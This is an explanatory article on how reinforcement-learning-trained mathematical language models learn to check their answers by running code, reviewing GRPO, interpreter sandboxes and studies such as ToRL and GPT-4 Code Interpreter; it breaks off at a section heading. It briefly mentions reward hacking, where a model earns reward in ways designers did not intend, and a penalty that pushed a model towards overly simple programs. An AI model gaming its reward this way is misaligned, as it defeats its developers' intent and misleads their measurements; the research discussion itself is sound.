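# How mathematical language models trained with reinforcement learning come to check their answers with code

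## What it means for a model to check its answer with code

In code-based self-verification, a language model that has answered a mathematics problem writes a short program to test the answer, then keeps or revises the answer depending on the output. For example, a model that has worked out in prose that an equation has the solution 7 may write two lines of Python that put 7 back into the equation. Researchers described this behaviour in 2023 in GPT-4 with its code interpreter, a commercial system that they could prompt but not train. From 2025, researchers also reported it in models that they had trained themselves by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right.

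### Rollouts, rewards and advantages

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a large body of text, including mathematics and program code, produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained on instructions or rewards. Some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Others first give it a *cold start*, which is supervised training on worked examples of the kind of solution they want.

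In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times. Each complete attempt, from the question to the final answer, is a *rollout*, and a rule gives it a numerical score. For mathematics, the score is usually an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a rollout 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program reads the answer from a marked box and compares it with the known one. Shang and colleagues trained only on problems with integer answers, because automatic checkers have difficulty recognising that two rearranged algebraic expressions are equal. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 1 and −1. They gave no credit for code that runs, partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

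Many of these experiments use an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It scores each rollout against the others on the same problem. The resulting score, the *advantage*, is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose three of eight rollouts on a problem end in the correct answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Training then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard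 deviation cancels the change.

Rare successes affect training more than common ones. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) writes the advantage of a rollout with reward r, on a problem with success rate p, as (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)), which gives a lone correct rollout among eight an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) therefore excluded problems from the later stages of training if their model already solved them every time.

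GRPO with an outcome reward also gives the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In the example, the step that solved the problem and a pointless remark two lines later both get an advantage of +1.29.

### The interpreter loop

In *tool-integrated reasoning*, a model's response alternates between text, code and the results of running that code. A *code interpreter* is a program that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox and returns what the code prints. The sandbox is isolated so that a faulty script cannot crash the training system.

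In the cycle Feng and colleagues describe, the model writes some text and then a block of code. Generation pauses when the model produces the marker that closes the block. The surrounding software extracts the code and runs it in the sandbox, then inserts the output, or the error message if the script crashed, into the response between two further markers. The model continues generating with that result in its context until it writes another block or gives a final answer.

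Implementations differ in which checks they allow. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses a sandbox that keeps variables from one block to the next, so a later program can inspect an earlier result directly. In the prompt that Hwang and colleagues used to generate their training examples, every block starts in a fresh process, so a later check has to copy in the number it is testing. The cap on runs matters more, because a model with a single run cannot compute an answer with one program and then check it with another. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, allowed one run per response by default because every call slows training, whereas Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 40 in their last stage.

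Training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens in a rollout, but the sandbox produced some of those tokens. If the training loss (the quantity that training pushes down) counted them, a correct rollout would teach the model to predict the sandbox's output, such as the "True" printed after a test. Developers therefore mask the output, which excludes it from the loss but leaves it in the context so the model can react to it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which applies the method to database queries, multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if a tool returned it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same rationale for tool use in general. When the code is a check, masking means that training can shape when the model writes a test and how it responds to the result, while the result itself comes from outside the model.

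The mask's practical importance is less settled. In *Tool-Star* (2025), a system with both a search engine and an interpreter, the reward fell rapidly to −1 once the developers removed the mask, although no such collapse had occurred in earlier work with a single tool. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* that masking made collapse much less likely with an interpreter alone. Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference with and without the mask, but they used supervised training, so there was no reward that could collapse.

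### Four uses of code

Code in a response is weak evidence that the model checked its answer, because the code may instead compute the answer, explore cases or repair an earlier program.

In a rollout that Hwang and colleagues print in full, computing an answer and checking it are easy to confuse. The problem, from the 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, is to count the integers up to 100 that equal a + b + ab for some pair of distinct positive integers a and b. The model's first program loops over the pairs and prints 70. This is computing, since there was no answer to test before the program ran. Of the four programs that follow, one reruns the loop with a revised stopping rule, one splits the 70 values into 48 odd and 22 even, one recounts them after substituting u = a + 1 and v = b + 1, and the last lists values that the formula misses.

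All four come after the answer, and Hwang and colleagues describe them all as forms of correction or checking, but they are not equally useful. The recount could have exposed a mistake by producing a different number. The split by parity, which the paper presents as a guard against off-by-one errors, could not have exposed one, because the counts of odd and even members in any set of integers add up to its size.

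The model explores before it has an answer. One worked example in Hwang and colleagues' prompt is about colouring a 100 × 100 grid, and its second program tabulates the largest number of colours a row can hold for each k from 10 to 14. The table shows where a threshold might lie, and the solution builds on it.

Repair starts from an error message. *ToRL* shows a model evaluating a polynomial with a program that stops on a type error; the model rewrites the program and it runs. Researchers often call this self-correction, but it differs from checking an answer. The interpreter prompted the correction, and success means only that the program no longer crashes, which can be true even if it uses the wrong formula.

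A model verifies when it writes code to test an answer or intermediate step it has already produced. The most common statistic in this literature, the *code ratio*, is the share of responses that contain any code, so it does not separate verification from the other three uses of code. Feng and colleagues saw the ratio rise to nearly 98% during training, but it would be the same if every program computed an answer and none tested one.

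A model can also do a kind of checking in the opposite direction, using prose to test the result of its code. In their work on teaching models to use tools, Li and colleagues observed models that received a correct result from the interpreter and then laboriously redid the calculation in prose. They named this "code result distrust" and prepared training examples to discourage it.

### Candidate tests and second solutions

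A model can check its answer with code in two ways. In a *candidate test*, the code substitutes the proposed answer into the problem's conditions and checks whether they hold. If the problem asks for a real number x with x³ − 5x² = 98 and the model proposes 7, the code computes 343 − 245 and confirms that the result is 98. In a *second solution*, the code solves the problem again and the two answers are compared. If the model has used a formula to find that the first 100 odd numbers sum to 100² = 10,000, a loop that adds 1 + 3 + … + 199 should also print 10,000.

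The candidate test does not need to know how to find the answer, only how to recognise it. The second solution needs a complete method, and it may repeat a misreading of the question that spoiled the first attempt. On the other hand, many questions leave no choice. The AIME problem asks "how many", and there is no equation into which one could put 70. The only way to check the count is to count again, preferably by a different route. (One such route: a + b + ab + 1 = (a + 1)(b + 1), so the integers in question are those for which n + 1 is composite but not the square of a prime. Of the 74 composite numbers up to 101, four are squares of primes, which leaves 70.)

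Hwang and colleagues regard after-the-fact checking as a weakness of ordinary tool-integrated reasoning. They argue that the interpreter contributes no new computation when a model finishes a derivation in prose and runs code only to confirm it, and they trained their own model to reason in code from the start. Their complaint is fair when the check agrees with the answer, but the value of checking depends on how often the check disagrees and what the model does next.

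### Why an outcome reward might produce checks

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so a rollout that states a correct answer gets 1 whether or not it then tests that answer. Testing uses extra tokens and an interpreter call. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above that of the reference model it starts from, but the theorem does not show how the model reaches correct answers. If checks become more common in training, then, they must be connected to correct answers or to what the model already did.

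Checking may increase reward directly, because a check that exposes a wrong answer lets the model try to replace it, and each correct replacement changes the reward from 0 to 1. Whether checking raises the average reward depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the check tells right answers from wrong ones.

The model may also have the habit before reinforcement learning begins. In a *DeepSeekMath* experiment, training a small model on 400 billion tokens of code raised its score on competition problems solved with Python from 2.3% to 10.0%, without any reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues, in their work on tools, started the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly to reason in prose, with a sentence proposing to solve the problem with several Python calls. The rate at which the model used code rose from 50% to 90% on 100 problems. Both results are about writing code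 in general, not about checking, but they show that a model can have an ability it often leaves unused, and that a small change can make it use that ability more. Worked examples in a cold start can teach a habit even more directly.

A third possibility is that checks are reinforced because they occur alongside something else that earns reward, since every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose that two of the three correct rollouts and one of the five wrong ones in the earlier example of eight end with a check that changed nothing. The tokens of those checks receive advantages of +1.29, +1.29 and −0.77, so training makes checking more probable although no check affected any answer. Over many problems such accidents should roughly cancel, because a habit unrelated to correctness gets an average advantage of zero. A useless check can spread steadily only if it tends to occur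 with correct answers for some other reason. For instance, a rollout that finds the answer quickly has more room left for a check before it hits the length limit.

There is some evidence that useless steps can persist under outcome rewards. Shang and colleagues measured the share of tool calls that failed in correctly answered rollouts under plain GRPO. It fell early in training, then levelled off at about 10% for one model and 15% for another. The failed calls didn't help, but they persisted because the answers that followed them were right. This doesn't show that training makes useless steps more common.

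### What "emergent" claims

Papers in this field often call checking, or code repair, *emergent*. Here the word means that a behaviour appears or grows during training without being directly rewarded. This is a weaker claim than calling the behaviour new, which would require it to be absent from the model's output before reinforcement learning, from the prompt, and from any worked examples.

The mechanics of training make strict novelty unlikely. GRPO can only reinforce what turns up in a rollout, so a behaviour needs some probability before the reward can act on it. That probability can be small. Hwang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 128 problems at every step, or 1,024 in all, so a habit that occurs once in a thousand attempts would turn up about once per step. A researcher who reads a few dozen outputs of the untrained model would probably miss it, and would see it "appear"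 later. (How far reinforcement learning creates habits, as opposed to amplifying existing ones, is in dispute.)

Claims that checking emerges therefore differ in which other sources the researchers ruled out. In *ToRL*, Li and colleagues started from base models, without first training them on worked examples, and used a prompt that asks for programs but does not mention checking. When they say that certain behaviours "emerge without explicit instruction", they rule out the prompt and worked examples as sources of checking, but not pretraining. Feng and colleagues also call code self-correction emergent, but they trained their model on worked examples with code and interpreter output before reinforcement learning began.

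Hwang and colleagues went further than either by removing from their examples every solution in which any code block had failed, so the cold start could not demonstrate recovery from an error. After the cold start, the model still reached the right answer in 42.9% of the rollouts whose first block crashed, and reinforcement learning raised that by more than 20 percentage points. The model could recover before reinforcement learning presumably because the model they started from, which had already been trained in long reasoning, could do so to some extent. In the sense used here, the later growth is emergent even though the behaviour already existed.

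## Checking on request: GPT-4 Code Interpreter in 2023

The term *code-based self-verification* comes from a study that involved no training. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could write and run Python would test its own answers if a prompt told it to. Their revised version (2024), published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, added comparisons. Most of their experiments use MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.

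### Limiting how often the model could run code

Zhou and colleagues first ran a pilot experiment to test how much the system's performance depended on its interpreter. They gave it the MATH problems with three different prompts. Accuracy was 60.80% when the prompt forbade code, 67.58% when it allowed one block of code, and 69.69% when it set no limit. Code improved accuracy most on the hardest problems.

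In one of the paper's examples, the model had to find the smallest possible m + n when m and n have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126. All three attempts correctly started from m × n = 6 × 126 = 756. Without code, the model listed factor pairs by hand and chose 21 + 36 = 57. With one block of code, it searched all the factor pairs and returned 27 + 28 = 55, although 27 and 28 have no common factor above 1. With no limit on code blocks, it computed the product, reasoned in prose that both numbers must be multiples of 6, and ran a narrower search that correctly found 18 + 42 = 60.

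Unlimited runs also let the model respond to strange results. On a problem about waiting for a bus, its program printed −311 minutes. The model wrote that a wait cannot be negative and revised the calculation, got 331 twice, and then changed its method and reached the correct answer, 18. Zhou and colleagues call this self-debugging. It resembles verification, except that no program tested the answer. The model reacted to an impossible output, and would have missed a wrong number that was plausible.

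Prompts that led to more code runs also had higher accuracy, but this is weak evidence that more runs cause better answers, because the prompts differ in other ways too. The paper's 2023 version claimed to prove that more code improves accuracy, but the 2024 version claims only a possible correlation.

### The verification prompt

To get checks of the answer itself, Zhou and colleagues added a request to their 2023 prompt. After telling the model to solve the problem step by step with the interpreter, they wrote "please verify your answer using code interpreter". The prompt includes no worked examples.

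The model first solves the problem in text and code and states an answer. It then writes and runs a program to test that answer. If the answer passes, the model gives it as final. If it fails, the model revises its solution and, ideally, tests the new answer too. If the model finds no way to test the answer, it leaves the answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues sort the solutions by these outcomes as True, False and Uncertain, labels the model is not prompted to give.

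In one short example, the problem was to find the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000 / x⁴ is less than 1. Without the request, the model computed the fourth root, 100, and gave that as the answer. With the request, it reached 100 again, but then ran code to test 100 in the inequality. The output was False, since the fraction equals exactly 1. The model then tested 101, got True and answered 101. This is a candidate test, and it shows only that 101 satisfies the inequality. We know that 101 is the smallest such integer because 100 failed.

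Zhou and colleagues sorted the checks on 50 randomly chosen problems by type. Half were candidate tests, 22% were second solutions by another method, 18% were reviews of the solution part by part, and 10% were comparisons with a numerical approximation. Approximations can be imprecise. For example, the model checked the infinite sum of arctan √n − arctan √(n + 1) by adding the first 10,000 terms, which gives about −0.775. The exact value is −π/4, or about −0.785, so this check could not distinguish the right answer from a wrong one within about 0.01 of it.

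### How much the checks helped

The verification prompt raised accuracy on MATH from 69.69% to 73.54%. The gain varied by subject, from 8.4 points in number theory to 0.2 in prealgebra, where the model already scored 86.3%. In geometry it was only 0.6 points, although the model got almost half of those problems wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry often depends on diagrams.

Some of the 3.85 points may not come from checking, because the prompt in the 2024 version also asks for code "even in every sub-step", which could help the model find the answer in the first place. The two versions word the prompt differently but report the same score, so it is unclear which wording produced it.

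A comparison with checks in prose gives better evidence that the code mattered. When Zhou and colleagues told the model to verify its answer in words, accuracy was 69.29%, slightly lower than with no check. In one failure that shows why, the model used a wrong formula to sum 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for n from 8 to 23 and got 302,064. In its check, it wrote that it could not add the terms by hand, then that the method was sound and the answer true. Each term equals (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴, so the correct sum is 24⁴ − 8⁴ = 327,680. Running a loop over the 16 terms would have exposed the mistake.

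Zhou and colleagues also examined a small sample of 100 problems to see how often a check changed the outcome. The reasoning before the check was wrong in 19 problems. A sound check led the model to the correct answer in 7 of these, and the check was also faulty in the other 12. In another 5 problems, the reasoning was right but the check was wrong, which put a correct answer at risk.

A check can also correctly detect an error without leading the model to fix it. In one printed solution, the model computed an angle as 60° when the correct value was 120°. Its check returned False, but the model attributed this to the direction of the vectors and kept 60°. In another, it rejected a wrong list of integers, then gave a different wrong list without testing it.

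### What a verdict of True is worth

Zhou and colleagues compared the verdicts with the correctness of the final answers. Of the answers marked True, 95.88% were correct, compared with 73.54% of all answers. Among correct answers with a verdict of True or False, 79.11% were marked True. Some of the rest are probably answers that the model corrected after a failed check but did not test again, so they kept the label False.

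The 95.88% figure may make the checks look more discerning than they are. Easy problems are easier to solve and often easier to check, so True verdicts could be concentrated on easy problems even if the check could not tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same problem. The figure also does not show what share of wrong answers pass the check.

Some checks cannot catch the relevant mistake. In another attempt at the angle problem, the model reached the correct answer of 120° and checked it by multiplying the lengths of its two vectors by the cosine of 120°, which gave back the dot product it had started from. The same check would also have passed the wrong answer of 60°, which comes from reversing one vector, because the check reuses the vectors without testing their directions.

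### Weighting votes by the verdict

A better test of the verdicts is whether they help to choose between different answers to the same problem. In *majority voting*, a model solves a problem several times and the most common answer wins. Zhou and colleagues gave each vote a weight that depends on its verdict:

Score(a) = w_T × (True votes for a) + w_U × (Uncertain votes for a) + w_F × (False votes for a)

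Their illustration uses weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The question is the 39th decimal digit of 1/19, whose digits repeat every 18 places, so the 39th is the same as the third, which is 2. Out of ten attempts, six answer 5 and four answer 2, and a plain majority would choose the wrong digit. But only one of the six votes for 5 is marked True, with one Uncertain and four False, while the votes for 2 are three True and one Uncertain. The scores are:

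- for 5: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3
- for 2: 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.5

The weighted vote therefore chooses 2.

On MATH, with 16 attempts per problem and the verification prompt, a plain vote scored 83.54% and the weighted vote 84.32%. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the preference, giving False verdicts a weight of 1 and the others 0.5, the weighted vote did worse than the plain one. The verdicts therefore carry some information about which answer to a given problem is right, not only about which problems are easy. But the original weighting improves on the plain vote by only 0.78 points, presumably because the most common answer is usually correct already.

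### Where the rise from 53.9% to 84.3% came from

The 2023 abstract describes the result on MATH as a rise from 53.9% to 84.3%. The lower figure comes from a different system, GPT-4 without an interpreter, in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). Zheng, Liu and colleagues asked the model each question, then kept asking with a hint that the answer was near its previous one until two answers in a row agreed, so the baseline already included a kind of rechecking in prose. This method raised accuracy from 50.36% to 53.90%, the best published result on MATH at the time.

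The reported scores allow the rise of 30.42 points to be split into steps:

| Set-up | Accuracy on MATH | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with progressive hints, no interpreter | 53.90% | – |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, told not to use code | 60.80% | +6.90 |
| One block of code allowed | 67.58% | +6.78 |
| No limit on code | 69.69% | +2.11 |
| Verification prompt added | 73.54% | +3.85 |
| Plain vote over 16 attempts | 83.54% | +10.00 |
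| Votes weighted by verdict | 84.32% | +0.78 |

Plain voting, which needs no checks, produces the largest gain. The 2024 version adds a result for plain voting without the verification prompt, which scored 79.88%. Adding the prompt to plain voting therefore raised the score by 3.66 points. Whether the prompt or voting is added first, the prompt and the weights together account for about 4.5 points, or roughly 15% of the rise. The abstract of the 2024 version no longer includes the 53.9% figure.

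In the first step in the table, the Code Interpreter beat the older result while using almost no code. Zheng and colleagues used different prompts, but the underlying model had probably changed too. Zhou and colleagues could only prompt the system, so their study cannot show how it became able to check its work.

It does show that in 2023 a capable model could already write a check, run it and act on the result after a one-sentence request. *ToRL* later reported that a model whose training the researchers controlled made such checks without being asked. The verification prompt also raised the MATH score of CodeLlama-34B, a much weaker open model, from 9.12% to 13.36%. The instruction to use code may have contributed more to that gain than the checks did.

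Later models surpassed all these scores long ago. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the strongest models scored too high on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, for it to separate them well, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no results on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably distinguished the best models.

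### Programs as filters on votes

Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, excluded doubtful answers from the vote instead of giving them less weight. They tested this on 13 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote 16 solutions in prose, and a translator model turned each one into a Python program. If the program's output differed from the answer in the prose, they didn't count that answer. If no solution passed, they counted all the answers.

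The filter matched or beat plain voting for every model on all eight sets of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-2-7B gained 18 points. Its solutions were translated by Phi-3-mini, which answered about 86% of these problems correctly by itself, compared with about 30% for Llama-2-7B. Some of the gain may therefore come from Phi-3-mini correcting the solutions as it translated them. When Phi-3-mini filtered its own solutions, the gain was 0.9 points. For the harder MATH-500 problems, Toh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the translator.

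They also measured the share of wrong answers that pass, which is missing from the 2023 study. In their test of the translator, 97.3% of correct solutions passed, but so did 33.9% of wrong ones. At these rates, if half of a model's solutions are correct, about 74% of those that pass will be correct. If only a quarter are correct, about 49% of those that pass will be. The filter is therefore much less trustworthy on problems the model usually gets wrong.

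The high rate of false acceptance fits how the filter works. The program follows the plan of the prose solution, so it can expose bad arithmetic but tends to repeat a misreading of the question. In a sample of 50 problems that both methods got wrong, 20% of the errors under plain voting were calculation errors. With the filter, none were, and 82% were misunderstandings of the problem.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) later used weighted votes in training, in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on problems without known answers, rewarding whichever answer was most common. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. They therefore had a separate verifier model test each rollout with code and gave extra votes to those that passed, so the check helped decide which answer counted as correct. Compared with plain voting, this raised the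 accuracy of a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500.

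## ToRL: checks that appear in training from a base model

In *ToRL*, Li and colleagues trained their models themselves and, unlike Zhou and colleagues, never asked them to check their answers. But the paper includes a response from late in training in which a model tests its answer with code and then corrects it.

### Training without worked examples

The two base models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Li and colleagues gave them no cold start, but the models had already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a pretraining corpus of over a trillion tokens that includes web pages, exam questions, snippets of code, and questions and answers written by earlier instruction-trained models. Alibaba also built a set of solutions that combine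 prose with Python, but used it later, to train the "instruct" versions of the models.

Li and colleagues collected 75,149 competition problems whose answers a program can check, leaving out proofs, and selected 28,740 of them with a balanced spread of difficulty. At each training step, the model generated 16 rollouts for each of 128 problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and GRPO converted these rewards into advantages. In the main experiments, the reward did not depend on the model's code.

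ToRL's prompt asked the model to use code but did not ask it to check its answers. It told the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs to solve the problem above" and to put the final answer in a box. Yang and colleagues had used the same sentence to test their instruct models with an interpreter. ToRL's template keeps the word "above", although the problem now comes below the instruction.

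By default, each response could run code only once. The system ignored any later block of code, and the model had to continue in prose. If the program crashed, the model saw the last line of the error message but could not run a corrected version.

### Scores on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each problem got a single attempt. For comparison, they gave Alibaba's instruct models the same interpreter and one-call limit. AMC 2023 is another American school competition, easier than the AIME, and OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

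| Benchmark | Li and colleagues, 7B | Instruct model, 7B | Li and colleagues, 1.5B | Instruct model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| AIME 2025 | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| AMC 2023 | 30 of 40 (75.0%) | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 22 of 40 (55.0%) |
| MATH-500 | 411 of 500 (82.2%) | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 389 of 500 (77.8%) | 369 of 500 (73.8%) |
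| OlympiadBench | 49.9% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 41.3% |

The 7B model's five scores average about 56.1%, compared with 47.4% for the instruct model. Li and colleagues also trained a 7B model by reinforcement learning without an interpreter, and it scored about 14 points lower on AIME 2024, or roughly four problems.

The AIME margins could easily change in a repeat run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that when nine models were each evaluated 20 times with only the random seed changed, their scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was worst on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 because those sets are so small. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar warning about single runs on AIME 2025. Greedy decoding removes sampling randomness at test time, but a second training run can still produce a different model. When Wang, Qian and colleagues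 (2025) repeated the 7B training with up to three calls in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, their model solved 11 problems from 2024 and 8 from 2025, instead of 13 and 9.

The trained models beat the instruct models on all five benchmarks and at both sizes, which is more convincing. But these scores measure the benefit of the whole training method, not of checking alone.

### More code, and a penalty that did not help

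The prompt asked for programs, and the base model wrote them in 40% of its responses when training began. Over the first 100 training steps, the reward raised this share, called the code ratio, to 80%. The share of programs that ran without errors also rose, and it was higher in responses with correct answers.

That correlation led Li and colleagues to try a penalty in a separate run with the 1.5B model. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any response whose code failed to execute, but accuracy did not improve. They suspect the penalty taught the model to write very simple programs, which crash less often but also solve fewer problems.

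With GRPO, the penalty for crashed code may also make correct solutions less probable. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a problem are correct, but four contain a program that crashed. Without the penalty, every advantage is zero. With it, twelve rollouts have a reward of 1 and four have 0.5, so the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. The four get an advantage of (0.5 − 0.875) / 0.217 ≈ −1.73, so training makes these four correct solutions less probable. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, describe the same effect with a bonus for running code early, and in their experiment it made the training reward collapse. Li and colleagues report that the penalty did not help, but they report no collapse.

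This kind of penalty would also discourage checks, because a correct response would lose half a point if it ended with a test that crashed.

### The twelve numbered balls

The clearest case of checking in the paper is an abridged response to a problem in which three people share twelve balls numbered 1 to 12. The task is to find the other three balls that person C took. The model reasons in prose and concludes that they are 2, 10 and 13, although no ball is numbered 13 and the same sentence limits the choice to numbers from 2 to 12.

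The model then introduces a program with the words "Here is the Python code to verify the solution". The program adds the numbers from 1 to 12 to get 78, and divides by three to get each person's total, 26. It ends by printing C's remaining balls as 3, 10 and 12. The model replaces its first answer with these numbers, which Li and colleagues count as correct.

This program is a second solution, despite how it is introduced. It computes its own three numbers, and the model finds the mistake by comparing them with the earlier ones. A candidate test would instead have taken 2, 10 and 13 as input and reported whether they met the conditions.

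A program that tested only whether C's balls totalled 26 would have accepted the wrong answer of 2, 10 and 13, because both sets of three numbers add up to 25 and leave 1 for C's fourth ball. To catch the mistake, the program would also have had to test whether each number was on a ball. The second solution avoided this problem because it generated its answer from the balls that exist.

A second solution has a different weakness, because a disagreement does not show which answer is wrong. Here the 13 shows which one is. If the prose had ended with 4, 9 and 12, which also add up to 25, the model would have had two possible answers and no test to decide between them. It could have trusted the program because programs rarely make arithmetic errors, but a program can still encode the wrong conditions.

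The final answer is also just the program's output. If the model had run the same program first and never stated an answer in prose, it would have earned the same reward with fewer tokens. The prose may have helped the model write the program, but the wrong answer contributed nothing.

The twelve-ball response fits the default limit of one call, but two other examples in the paper do not, so they probably come from runs with a higher limit. In the polynomial example described earlier, where the model repairs a type error, the interpreter returns output twice. In an example at the start of the paper, a program's output conflicts with the model's reasoning, and the model runs more code to investigate.

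### When a check counts as ineffective code

Li and colleagues also measured how much of the model's code was "effective". They tracked the share of code that the interpreter ran successfully and the share that the model wrote before its final answer. The second measure excludes code "used solely for correctness verification" after the answer, so those checks count as ineffective. Both shares rose during training, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write less ineffective code. Yet they present the twelve-ball check, which came after an answer, as an example of reflection produced by training.

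If a growing share of code comes before the answer, a shrinking share comes after it, so checking seems to have taken up less of the model's code as training went on. The number of checks could still have risen, because the model was also writing more code. For example, if 40 of 100 responses contain one program each and 15 of those programs come after the answer, checks make up 37.5% of the programs. If 80 responses later contain one program each and 20 of those come after the answer, the share falls to 25% but the number of checks rises to 20. When the code ratio doubles, checks become rarer only if their share of the code falls by more than half.

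The measure also depends on which answer counts as final. In the twelve-ball response, the program comes after the first answer and before the last one. If the last answer is the final one, this check counts as effective code because it was written before that answer. The measure would then exclude mainly checks that changed nothing, and its rise could even partly reflect an increase in useful checks.

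The example and the trend therefore support the claim that a model with no cold start and no request for checks could test an answer with code and replace a wrong answer with a right one. They do not show that training created the habit, because the base model may already have done this occasionally when training began.

The example and the trend also do not show that checks became more common. One response cannot establish a rate, and the only relevant measured trend is, if anything, evidence that checks became less common. Settling the question would require counting the programs that test an existing answer at the first and last training steps, and recording how many of them changed the answer.

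### Only one call to spend

The limit of one call offers a simple explanation for the shift towards code before the answer, since a model that spends its call on solving the problem has none left for a check. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, show how rarely the call goes unused. In their comparison run of the method with a 1.5B model and a limit of one, the model made an average of 0.90 calls per problem on AIME 2024 and 0.97 on AIME 2025. (They started from an instruct model, so this is not an exact copy of the original experiment.)

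Some invented numbers show what the outcome reward would favour. Suppose a model gets 40% of a set of problems right in prose and 60% right by writing a program. If it spends its call on solving, it scores 60%. If it solves in prose and spends the call on a candidate test that never errs, it keeps its 40% and finds out that the other answers are wrong, but it has to replace those without running any more code. It would need to fix a third of them just to draw level:

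0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6

The model has already failed at these problems in prose, so it would probably struggle to fix a third of them. Writing a program as a second solution does not help either, because if the model always adopts the program's answer, as it did with the twelve balls, it scores 60% whether or not it first tried the problem in prose. The reward therefore favors solving with code where programs are clearly more accurate than prose. A candidate test more easily improves the score on problems where a program would do no better than prose, since any wrong answer the model fixes is then a gain.

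Allowing more calls removes this conflict, but the results do not show that the models used the extra calls for checking. When Li and colleagues raised the limit from one call to two for the 1.5B model, average accuracy rose by about 2 points, but training slowed. The model could have used the second call to check its work, repair a crashed program or carry out another step of the calculation.

With a limit of three calls, the 7B model that Wang and colleagues trained made about 2.1 per problem. They trained another version with a reward that was higher for correct answers reached with fewer calls, and it made only 0.7 to 0.8 per problem. It solved 11 problems from AIME 2024, as before, and 7 from AIME 2025 instead of 8. About two-thirds of the calls were therefore unnecessary, at least for a model that had learned to work without them. Some may have been checks that confirmed a correct answer,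 and others arithmetic that the model could do in prose.

Outcome rewards also do not always lead models to run code earlier. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model, and observed that such models often reasoned mostly in prose and ran code only at the end, for a last calculation or a check. On AIME 2025, the first call came after about 4,000 tokens on average, and the model ran code 1.3 times per problem. Lin and Xu then adjusted the advantages to favour early code, keeping the adjustment small enough that a correct answer always had a positive advantage. The first call moved to about 1,000 tokens and the number of runs rose to 3.3, but accuracy did not change significantly. A model can therefore run code much earlier without a significant change in accuracy, so the rising share of code before the answer in *ToRL* is not by itself evidence that the later checks were useless.

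## ZeroTIR: code use grows, but most solutions run code once

A model that can run code only once must choose whether to use it to solve the problem or to check an answer. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (Mai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes some experiments in which models could run code up to 20 times. The models used code more as training went on, but in over 90% of the correct responses that used code, they ran it only once.

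### Starting from general base models

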